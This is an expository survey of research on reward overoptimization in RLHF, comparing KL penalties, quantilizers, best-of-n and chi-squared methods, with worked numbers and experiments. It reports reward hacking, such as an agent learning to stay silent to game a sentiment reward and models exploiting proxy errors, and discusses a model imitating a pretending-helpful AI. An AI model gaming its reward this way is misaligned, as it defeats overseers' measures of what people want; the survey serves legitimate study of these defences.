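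Korbak and colleagues concluded that RLHF works because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Reward maximisation degenerates without the KL penalty, while other methods that match a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning.

One forum reader disagreed, arguing that a model should usually give the output that looks best instead of choosing at random. This reader said designers could reward variety if people wanted it, and that staying close to a distribution of web text seemed more like a hack. Another reader answered that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on complex tasks, in which case staying close to existing text protects against bad feedback. The Bayesian interpretation doesn't settle this, because it uses exp(U/β) as the evidence for an update, and if U overrates a reply, the update makes that reply more likely than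 it should be.

Another objection on the forums was that the result matters only if training reaches Q*. The standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), improves the policy through many small, restricted changes, and in practice it seems to have difficulty reaching the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, likewise treat the Bayesian result as a limit that is only suggestive of what real training does. They note that models trained with reinforcement learning often settle on one high-scoring way of answering and neglect others that are just as good. Q* would keep equally good answers in their original proportions.

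Korbak and colleagues also acknowledged that their account didn't explain why the expected reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment* (2024) later showed that a relationship of this kind sets an upper limit on the expected reward of any policy, however it was trained, provided that very high rewards are rare enough under the base policy.

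### What each method caps

A quantilizer's KL divergence is log(1/q), because its density ratio is 1/q for every action it keeps. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the general rule that sampling from a distribution until the result falls in a chosen set gives a KL divergence of minus the logarithm of that set's probability. A quantilizer's divergence is lower than log(1/q) if several actions tie at the cut-off or one action straddles it. In the earlier example with four actions and q = 0.1, it is about 1.75 nats instead of 2.30.

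*Best-of-n* can select a text only if it is among the n samples from the base policy, and the chance of that is at most n times the text's base probability. The density ratio therefore never exceeds n, so best-of-n satisfies Taylor's cost constraint with q = 1/n.

Best-of-n sampling and quantilization differ in how they weight texts below the top. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives the density ratio as nFⁿ⁻¹ for a text that outscores a fraction F of the base policy's output, assuming no ties. Under best-of-10, the best texts become ten times as likely, a text at the 90th percentile about 3.9 times as likely, and a median text 0.02 times as likely. A 0.1-quantilizer makes everything above the 90th percentile ten times as likely and drops the rest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*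 (2025) also analyses a version of best-of-n that draws a random number of samples, one plus a Poisson number with average μ. Its density ratio never exceeds the average number of draws, μ + 1.

Many papers stated that the KL divergence of best-of-n is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, the model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is very unlikely, as is usual for long replies. Its error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output.

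A limit on KL divergence alone doesn't put a fixed cap on the density ratio. The table compares the methods on the earlier example of a thousand equally likely actions with scores from 1 to 1,000, where the highest-scoring action causes a hidden harm of 10,000.

| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | Highest density ratio | Expected U | Expected cost | Expected V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 2.30 | 10 | 950.5 | 100 | 850.5 |
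| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 10.0 | 909.6 | 99.6 | 810.0 |
| Best-of-26 | 2.30 | 25.7 | 963.5 | 257 | 706.7 |
| Q* with β = 36.8 | 2.30 | 26.8 | 963.7 | 268 | 695.5 |

The 0.1-quantilizer and best-of-10 have almost the same cap, but the quantilizer achieves a higher U, as Taylor's optimality theorem guarantees. At a divergence of 2.30 nats, Q* has the highest U, but it takes the loophole 2.7 times as often as the quantilizer. If there were no loophole, V would equal U and Q* would be the best policy in the table.

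Best-of-26 scores almost as high on U as Q* does. This fits a general result from Gui and colleagues, who found that best-of-n has very nearly the highest *win rate* possible for a policy with the same KL divergence from the base policy. A policy's win rate is the chance that its output scores higher than a draw from the base policy.

### A one-in-a-million event

The density ratios in the table differ by less than a factor of three because the scores are evenly spaced. They can differ more if the proxy gives one rare event an exceptionally high score.

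Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million under the base policy. The new policy raises this probability to x and scales down everything else in equal proportion, which is the way to do it with the lowest KL divergence. If p is the original probability, the divergence is

x log(x/p) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

With a limit of 1 nat, x can be as high as about 9.5%. The action is then about 95,000 times as likely as before, but the logarithm of 95,000 is only about 11.5. Because the policy takes this action 9.5% of the time, it adds about 1.09 nats to the average. The other actions are slightly less likely than before, which brings the average down to 1.

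A quantilizer 1 nat from the base policy has q = 1/e, or about 0.37, and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 2.7 in a million. Best-of-6, the largest n for which the KL formula gives less than 1 nat, can raise it to at most 6 in a million. If the event does a million units of harm and nothing else does any, the base policy's expected harm is 1 unit. The expected harm is at most 2.7 units for the quantilizer and at most 6 for best-of-6, but it could be about 95,000 for some other policy 1 nat away.

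The limit permits 9.5%, but that figure is not a forecast. Q* would reach it only if the proxy scored the event about 11.6β above everything else. Designers can rule this out by bounding the reward, which Hubinger and colleagues recommend because it limits the size of the Bayesian update. If U always lies between 0 and 1, no density ratio under Q* can exceed exp(1/β), so a β of 0.44 keeps every ratio below ten. However, this cap applies to Q*, and training may produce a different policy, whereas the cap on best-of-n follows from the sampling procedure itself.

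Beirami and colleagues note that, in practice, developers of language models can optimise the penalised objective only on average over a set of prompts, so the divergence is averaged over prompts too. A policy with an average divergence of 1 nat could make the one-in-a-million event certain on about 7% of prompts and leave the rest unchanged. The caps on quantilization and best-of-n hold for each prompt separately.

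### Elegance or optimality

The commenter's description is fair at least about the aim, since both methods start from a distribution that people trust and improve on it by a limited amount. Another forum contributor thought this part of Taylor's work mattered less than her optimality theorem.

The two methods protect against different kinds of hidden cost. If c is the hidden cost, so that V = U − c, a standard inequality guarantees any policy

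expected V ≥ expected U − β × KL − β log E₀[exp(c/β)],

where E₀ is the average under the base policy. Q* maximises the part of this that the policy can influence. The guarantee is useful only if the last term is small, which requires exp(c/β) to have a moderate average under the base policy. Taylor's guarantee requires only that c itself have a low average.

This matters most for rare disasters. Suppose the designers can accept a last term of β log 2, and all the harm comes from one event. If the event has a probability of one in a million, its harm can be at most about 13.8β. If the event is a million times rarer, that limit only doubles, to about 27.6β, whereas under Taylor's condition it would grow a millionfold.

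A KL penalty is therefore a reasonable protection against ordinary degradation, such as output that gradually stops reading like normal text. But Taylor's optimality theorem, which is what matters for the catastrophes she had in mind, doesn't apply to a KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that when errors in the proxy are heavy-tailed, a policy can score arbitrarily high on U with almost no gain in V. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) propose a chi-squared measure, which gives large density ratios much more weight.

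Best-of-n is closer to Taylor's proposal, and the same contributor considered it a simpler and almost equally good way to implement a quantilizer, but it needs n draws for every reply. Hubinger and colleagues mention another approximation, the *decision transformer*, a model that predicts a reward first and then an output that would earn it. The user can approximate a quantilizer by asking for a moderately high reward instead of the maximum. But asking for a reward higher than any the model saw in training may demand more than it can do, and Hubinger and colleagues consider this more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning.

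### What makes a language model a safe base

Like Taylor's bound, all these limits are useful only if the base policy is safe. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody has checked that apple. With a language model, designers need to know how many of its likely outputs are harmful and whether the proxy tends to rank them highly.

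Pretraining doesn't resolve this. It minimises a KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over human text instead of the model's own. This penalises the model for giving a low probability to things people write, but hardly at all for sometimes writing things no person would.

Suppose a model reproduces human text perfectly 99% of the time and otherwise writes something no human would write. Its divergence by the pretraining measure is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats per text, which would be easy to miss. If the proxy ranked the strange texts highest, a 0.01-quantilizer would produce only those texts. This is consistent with Taylor's theorem, because the base policy already had a 1% chance of producing them. Developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of the behaviour they want before using it as the base. This brings the model closer to the careful person Taylor imagined, but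 they still need to estimate the remaining harm.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that safety also depends on whose text the model is predicting. A model's output may be safe to use if it predicts what a trustworthy researcher would write, but an accurate prediction of a malicious AI's output may be dangerous. They compare this to a person doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence, whom nobody should trust either. A user may not know which kind of author the model has inferred from a prompt.

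Rewarding the model for being helpful may not resolve the ambiguity, because a helpful AI and an AI pretending to be helpful could both write text that earns the reward. If their text scores equally well, Q* multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and leaves the base model's odds unchanged. If the pretender's text scores slightly higher, the odds can change sharply. Suppose the base model gives odds of 99 to 1 that the author is the helpful AI, but the pretender's text scores 0.5 higher and β is 0.1. Q* then multiplies the pretender's odds by exp(5), or about 148, which raises its probability from 1% to about 60%.

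This analysis assumes that the trained model is still predicting text, an assumption Hubinger and colleagues call the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis". They consider it plausible but uncertain, because training might instead turn the model's machinery for predicting goal-directed people into an agent with its own goals. They expect a KL penalty to make this less likely by forcing the model to remain good at general prediction. But a low KL divergence on the training prompts doesn't limit what such an agent would do on other prompts. Best-of-n leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so the best-of-n cap still applies on unfamiliar prompts, though the base model itself may be less safe there.

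## When a KL penalty fails, and what was proposed in its place

A policy can stay close to its base in KL divergence and still make a rare event common, as in the one-in-a-million example. Whether this raises the proxy score enough to outweigh the penalty depends on how large the proxy's rare errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) worked out which errors a KL penalty can handle and which it can't.

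### Errors with heavy tails

The proxy U is the sum of the true value V and an error X. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value rises. Financial returns have heavy tails, while the normal distribution has light ones.

Suppose the base policy scores above t on U with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. It then scores above 1,000 once in a billion times. A policy that does so 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base, has an average score about 15 higher and a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. The same gain requires even less divergence if the rare scores are higher. A policy that scores above a million once in 100,000 times also gains about 15, but its KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, which is a light tail, each policy would gain about 10 and have a KL divergence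 of about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if U has a heavy tail under the base policy, then for any gain in U, however large, and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy achieves the gain within the limit. If V has a light tail, a policy that close to the base policy must have almost the same average V, so nearly all of the gain in U is error. They called this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The result also applies to language models, because the reward depends only on the finished text, and a model can reproduce the required shift in probabilities one token at a time.

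The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that U and the KL divergence would both grow large, in which case V might grow too.

With light tails, the result can be the opposite. The best penalised policy weights each action by exp(U/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If V and X are independent, the policy therefore favours high V exactly as much as it would if the proxy had no error. If both are also standard normal, the expected V is 1/β, which is 2 when β is 0.5 and 10 when β is 0.1. Loosening the penalty keeps raising the expected V, provided V has no upper limit.

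This good news, unlike the bad news about heavy tails, depends on independence. Kwa and colleagues gave an example in which V is standard normal, and X has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of V, and every tail is light. Yet the highest values of U come almost entirely from ordinary options with large errors. However hard one selects for U, the expected V levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but either figure makes their point.)

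Quantilizers can also fail. Keeping only the actions whose U passes a threshold amounts to quantilizing, with a smaller q for a higher threshold. If X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected V falls back to the base policy's level as the threshold rises. At a fixed q, however, a quantilizer can make a one-in-a-billion score at most 1/q times as common, so it can't raise U without limit.

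### From a forum post to reward models

Kwa and Thomas had begun with the question Arbital left open, about when Goodhart's Curse applies. Their 2023 forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considered an agent that selects for high U. If V and X follow bell curves, an option with a very high U usually has a fair amount of each, because an extreme value of either is disproportionately rare. If both have heavy tails, almost all of the option's score comes from one of them, usually the one with the heavier tail. They published a post with proofs that May and another on KL penalties a year later.

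They had in mind a plan to have AIs write many proposals for alignment research and keep those that people rated highly. In their model, this works only if the raters' errors have light enough tails. They doubted that the errors would be independent of V, since ambitious plans probably have larger effects and are harder to judge. When a reader questioned the comparison between training and selection, the reply cited experiments in which U and V had diverged in a similar way under both.

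For the 2024 paper, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores for Llama's texts and the Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

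Sampling rarely produces texts with extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from Llama but gain only about 0.02 in reward. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so a sequence with an enormous score could still exist.

These light tails are puzzling because researchers have seen overoptimization with similar reward models. Kwa and colleagues concluded that errors in real reward models probably depend on V, and that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does. Bounding the reward, as Hubinger and colleagues recommend, would rule out the heavy-tailed case, but a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would get the same reward for a huge gain as for an even larger one, and likewise for losses.

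### An imitator that can't rule things out

The discussion so far has assumed a base policy that people trust. A language model's base policy is only a learned imitation of one, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is another reason a KL limit fails. A careful imitator can't reliably predict what the person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it has to give some probability to actions the person would never take. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions more likely.

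Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour. Each explanation is a program, and every extra bit of length halves its initial weight. They prove that whenever something happens for the first time, some policy can achieve nearly the highest possible expected U from then on while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays small. The divergence is small if short programs can describe U, the new event and a number related to the target score.

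To prove this, Cohen and colleagues take any program that explains the past data and add the exception "once the new event has happened, maximise U". The altered program fits the data equally well, because the event never happened in it. If the exception takes 20 extra bits, the imitator must give the altered programs at least about a millionth of the weight of the originals. A policy that follows the exception with certainty therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, even if the demonstrator would never behave that way.

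More data helps very little. The imitator rules out exceptions tied to events that have already happened, but simple new events keep occurring, just as developers of self-driving cars keep finding road conditions missing from their data. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A quantilizer that treated its whole future as one choice would do better here. With q at 0.01, it could follow the 20-bit exception at most about one time in ten thousand. Its safety still depends on the imitator giving dangerous behaviour a low probability, and that probability doesn't fall much with more data.

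#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument using the language model Mixtral as the base model. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment model scored the student's replies for positivity, and that score was the agent's reward. A constant KL penalty was hard to tune because it either failed to restrain an agent that had found a good strategy or stopped the agent from learning at all. They therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens.

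With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and by saying nothing the agent left room for many replies. It used most of its budget near the start, because after a few blank lines, more blank lines are likely under Mixtral. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

With a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base model, a policy can make a behaviour certain if the base model gives it a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly respond with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you", so the agent's behaviour probably differed more from people's than from Mixtral's. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above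 the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

In longer conversations with the same total budget, the average divergence per token was lower, but silence was as common as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more common at 20. Developers should therefore monitor total divergence as well as the average per token. The experiment shows that an agent can switch an imitator into a simple, non-human pattern with little KL divergence. It doesn't test the claim that strategies for maximising U are simple, since silence was both simple and well rewarded.

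Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrator's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true explanation is in the set, an action the demonstrator would never take gets a probability of zero, and any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is within the same limit of the demonstrator. The probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, so the proposal remains untested.

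### Charging for the ratio itself

A more practical repair is to replace the KL divergence with a measure that reacts more strongly to large density ratios. The *chi-squared divergence* of a new policy Q from a base policy P is

χ² = Σ Q(a) × Q(a)/P(a) − 1.

The χ² divergence averages the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm, as the KL divergence does. An action that has become a million times as likely adds 13.8 times its new probability to the KL divergence, but a million times that probability to χ².

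This gives better protection against rare disasters. If c is a hidden cost and E₀ is the average under the base policy, a standard inequality gives

expected cost ≤ √((1 + χ²) × E₀[c²]).

If a disaster becomes a million times rarer under the base policy, the harm it can do within the same bound grows a thousandfold. In the earlier comparison, that harm only doubled under a KL penalty and grew a millionfold under Taylor's condition.

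The best policy also looks more like a quantilizer. If training maximises expected U − (β/2) × χ², the solution is

Q(a) = P(a) × max(0, (U(a) − λ)/β),

where λ is the threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy drops every action that scores below λ, as a quantilizer does, but above λ the density ratio rises in a straight line instead of staying flat. If U lies between 0 and 1, no ratio exceeds 1 + 1/β. With β at 0.1 that is a cap of 11, compared with about 22,000 for the best policy under a KL penalty.

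In the example with a thousand actions and one loophole, a chi-squared policy with almost the same cap as the 0.1-quantilizer spreads its choices over the top 200 actions. Its expected V is about 834, compared with 810 for best-of-10 and 850.5 for the quantilizer.

Huang and colleagues illustrated the difference with an example. Suppose the base model gives a safe reply, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare replies each have a probability of 1 in 2,000; one is worth 1 and the other 0. All other replies are worth 0. If the training data contain neither rare reply, the reward model may swap their scores. If it does, and β is 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty gives the worthless rare reply 96% of the time, while the best policy under a chi-squared penalty gives it 0.6% of the time. A larger β improves the result under the KL penalty, but even the best setting yields the safe reply only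 about 94% of the time, compared with 99.4% for chi-squared.

They turned the idea into a training method by changing one line of *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. For technical reasons, their version keeps a KL term alongside the chi-squared one. They proved that the amount of data this method needs depends on how well the base model covers one good policy. For ordinary KL methods, the amount depends on how well the base model covers every policy the model might learn.

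### Penalising the states an agent reaches

A penalty on an agent's choice of actions can miss damage that builds up over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of an insulin delivery system whose proxy rewards saving money. Slightly smaller doses look much like the base policy's, but over time they can take a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore compares policies by their *occupancy measures*, which record how much time a policy spends in each state taking each action. Kosoy had limited the highest ratio between such measures in 2018, while Laidlaw and colleagues used the chi-squared divergence.

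They call U a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with V over the states and actions of the base policy. They proved that

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × (gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

with each gain in standard deviations under the base policy. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a policy that gains one standard deviation on U must gain at least half of one on V. They also proved that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee of this kind.

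The table shows the average V that agents reached in five tasks, where higher is better. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes but can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes all the plants look watered. In the chat task, a small reward model served as U and a larger one as V. A chat model that answers a single prompt has no later states to reach, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same.

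| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin delivery (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

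Without a penalty, V fell below the base policy's level in every task. For insulin delivery, nearly all the improvement came from penalising occupancy instead of actions, and the choice of divergence mattered little. Chi-squared made a large difference over KL only in the gridworld. In the chat task its advantage was 0.13, less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues reported each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest V. A designer who can't measure V would have to guess that strength. Their theorem suggests a value for it, but that value depends on r. Guessing may be less risky with chi-squared penalties on occupancy, which did well over a wider range of strengths than KL penalties on actions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a proxy.

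### Stopping before V can fall

Another approach leaves the objective alone and limits how long the agent trains. It addresses how far one can optimise U before V starts to fall, which Neth's conditions left open. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, represented each policy by its occupancy measure, a point inside a many-sided solid. A reward function is then a direction in that space, and the angle between U and V measures how much they disagree.

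Training starts at a point inside the solid and moves straight in the direction of U. If the angle between the directions of U and V is less than 90 degrees, V rises too. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the face, and V may start to fall while U is still rising. With each further turn, U rises more slowly and V becomes more likely to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues proved that if designers know the angle is at most θ, they should stop training when U's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its rate in the unobstructed direction. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops once U is rising at less than half that rate. Past this point, at least one V within the permitted angle would fall.

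They tested this in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. Without the rule, V rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With the rule, V never fell, but stopping early lost an average of 10% to 44% of the attainable reward, depending on the environment. The rule has to be this cautious because it must prevent a fall in every V within the angle, even though most of them would have kept rising. If the designers underestimate θ, they may get no protection. The rule also does not cap density ratios, and computing occupancy measures for a large model would take a lot of compute.

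### Softer choices among samples

Developers can also restrain a language model by changing how they choose among its replies, without retraining it. *Soft best-of-n* draws n replies and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(U/β). As β approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as n grows, it approaches the best policy under a KL penalty.

If U lies between 0 and 1, the method can make a reply at most n/(1 + (n − 1)exp(−1/β)) times as likely as it is under the base model. With ten samples and β at 0.5, this limit is about 4.5, compared with 10 for ordinary best-of-10.

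In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) tested soft selection with a small model, Olmo-2 1B, on prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. Another language model judged how harmless the replies were, as a stand-in for V. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline, but all the scores lay within a few hundredths of each other. Their bounds favour ordinary best-of-n when the reward model is accurate, so developers need some idea of how accurate it is before they choose β.

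Huang, Block and colleagues showed how to sample directly from the chi-squared solution in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). Their algorithm scores a batch of replies to estimate the threshold λ. It then draws new replies and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. If it accepts none, it returns one more ordinary sample from the base model.

In best-of-n, n sets both how widely the method searches and how far it can drift from the base model. The new algorithm separates the two, so a developer can fix β and draw as many samples as the available compute allows. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that its worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to the reward model's typical error. For best-of-n, even with the ideal n, a thousandfold reduction in that error may reduce the loss only about a hundredfold. Best-of-n does nearly as well as the new algorithm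 if the policy one hopes to match has a small maximum density ratio, as a quantilizer does.

They tested both methods on several tasks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a weak reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the new algorithm's accuracy did not fall. This supports the theory for ordinary errors in a reward model. But a cap on the density ratio should matter most for rare disasters, and a disaster that happens once in a million replies would barely change average scores for accuracy or harmlessness.

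## The KL penalty in training practice

Researchers were using a KL penalty to train neural networks years before anyone worked out these failures and repairs. The idea came from control theory, and the researchers who first applied it to language models gave their own reasons for it. Many developers have since stopped using the penalty when they train reasoning models and agents.

### From melodies to language models

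*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used reinforcement learning to improve a small neural network that wrote melodies. The network had learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note, but 63% of the notes it wrote were part of an overlong repetition. Jaques and colleagues rewarded melodies that followed rules from a composition textbook, such as staying in key. These rules did not fully describe good music, so the researchers also penalised KL divergence from the original network. They took this penalty from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent pursues a reward while staying near a prior policy.

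The researchers said that hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", and they wanted to keep the variety the network had learned from real songs. The excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A network trained on the rules alone drifted so far from the original network that the original assigned its notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly the same as for random notes.

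A second experiment illustrated that a penalty for leaving the base policy does little against an exploit that is already likely under that policy. The network generated chemical formulas for possible drugs, and it could exploit the reward by repeating a one-atom molecule or writing a long chain of carbon atoms. Jaques and colleagues blocked both exploits with extra penalties. The final network still tended to produce simple molecules, partly because carbon was already common in the original network's output, and the average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

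At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to human judgments of text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarise articles. They wrote that the KL penalty kept the output varied and stopped the policy from "moving too far from the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model. The people comparing the stories judged only style, so the penalty also served to keep the stories coherent. Without it, the model wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

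Runs with the same penalty strength β often ended at quite different KL divergences from GPT-2, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the team therefore fixed a target KL divergence, such as 10 nats for cheerful stories, and adjusted β during training. At each step they computed the relative error, (KL − target)/target, limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1 × the error. If the target is 10 nats and the model is at 15, the error of 0.5 is limited to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At 9 nats, β falls by 1%.

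The KL penalty can keep a model's text coherent without keeping its content acceptable, as one programming error showed. The error reversed the reward, but the model was still drawn towards natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the story was about. The team were asleep and didn't notice until training had finished.

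The KL penalty did not correct the labellers' mistakes. The model trained to summarise news copied whole sentences 98% of the time, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were looking for copied sentences as a quick check of accuracy.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) repeated two of the reasons for the penalty and tested progressively weaker versions of it. Labellers liked the summaries better at first, but with further optimization they liked them less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. Researchers had no theory for choosing β. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes choosing it "in an ad-hoc way" and using 0.02 for most runs.

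Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used the same method to train InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They added a penalty at each token "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". The model still did somewhat worse on standard language tests, so they also mixed in training on ordinary text. *RLCD* (2023) called the penalty "common practice". Nathan Lambert observes in the *Regularization* chapter of his online textbook on RLHF that many other regularization methods appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next.

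### Adoption by accident

The forum commenter was partly right that the field adopted quantilization by accident, to keep text from becoming incoherent. Ziegler and colleagues did want coherent text, and they credited the method to Jaques and colleagues. Neither of those papers cites Taylor. The InstructGPT paper doesn't either, although it cites *Corrigibility*, a MIRI paper, as an example of abstract alignment research.

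But the researchers also knew that the penalty protected against a faulty proxy. Jaques and colleagues distrusted their reward, Ziegler and colleagues worried about where the reward model was valid, and Ouyang and colleagues gave overoptimization as their reason for using the penalty. They achieved part of Taylor's aim by a different method. Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, co-wrote both the 2019 Ziegler paper and the InstructGPT paper, and he had written for MIRI's forum in 2015. He may have known about quantilizers, but nothing in the papers suggests that quantilizers influenced the method.

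The field also adopted less than Taylor had proposed. A quantilizer's guarantee is useful only to someone who has estimated the expected harm of the base policy, and these papers chose β by seeing what worked rather than from such an estimate.

The commenter also warned that developers could train in several stages and measure drift only from the model the previous stage produced. Lambert confirms that the reference model is sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. If each stage reaches the best penalised policy for the same U and β, it multiplies the probabilities by exp(U/β), so k stages have the same effect as one stage with β divided by k.

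In the earlier example with two replies, the base model gives the higher-scoring reply 10% of the time and β is 0.5. One stage of training raises that share to 45%, a second to 86% and a third to 98%. The last model is almost a maximiser, even though each stage has the same penalty.

### Measuring overoptimization with a "gold" model

Measuring how far one can optimise a reward model before V falls would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. The score from this 6-billion-parameter "gold" model served as V. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of replies and used the comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whose scores served as U. They then optimised a language model against U and recorded both scores.

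Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The average gold score, measured from the starting model's average, closely followed these formulas:

- best-of-n: V = d(a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: V = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and training data. In both cases, V rises and then falls. With best-of-n, it peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

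Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Their formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinite slope.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced overoptimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher V and gained less from training than a smaller one, but V peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both.

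One of their riddles shows how best-of-n can go wrong. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Samples (n) | Reply with the highest U | U | V (gold score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling answer about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

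The small reward model scored a tornado above the right answer. The gold model also made a mistake, scoring the pothole above the sponge. The experiment therefore measures how far one reward model departs from another and can't detect errors they share. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment also leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people really want.

#### A penalty that acted like early stopping

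Most of Gao and colleagues' experiments used no KL penalty. When they added penalties of different strengths, the gold score (V) at any given KL divergence stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made the model stop moving away from its starting point sooner, so stopping an unpenalised run early would have given the same V. The penalty raised the proxy score (U) at a given divergence, which widened the gap between U and V. They warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

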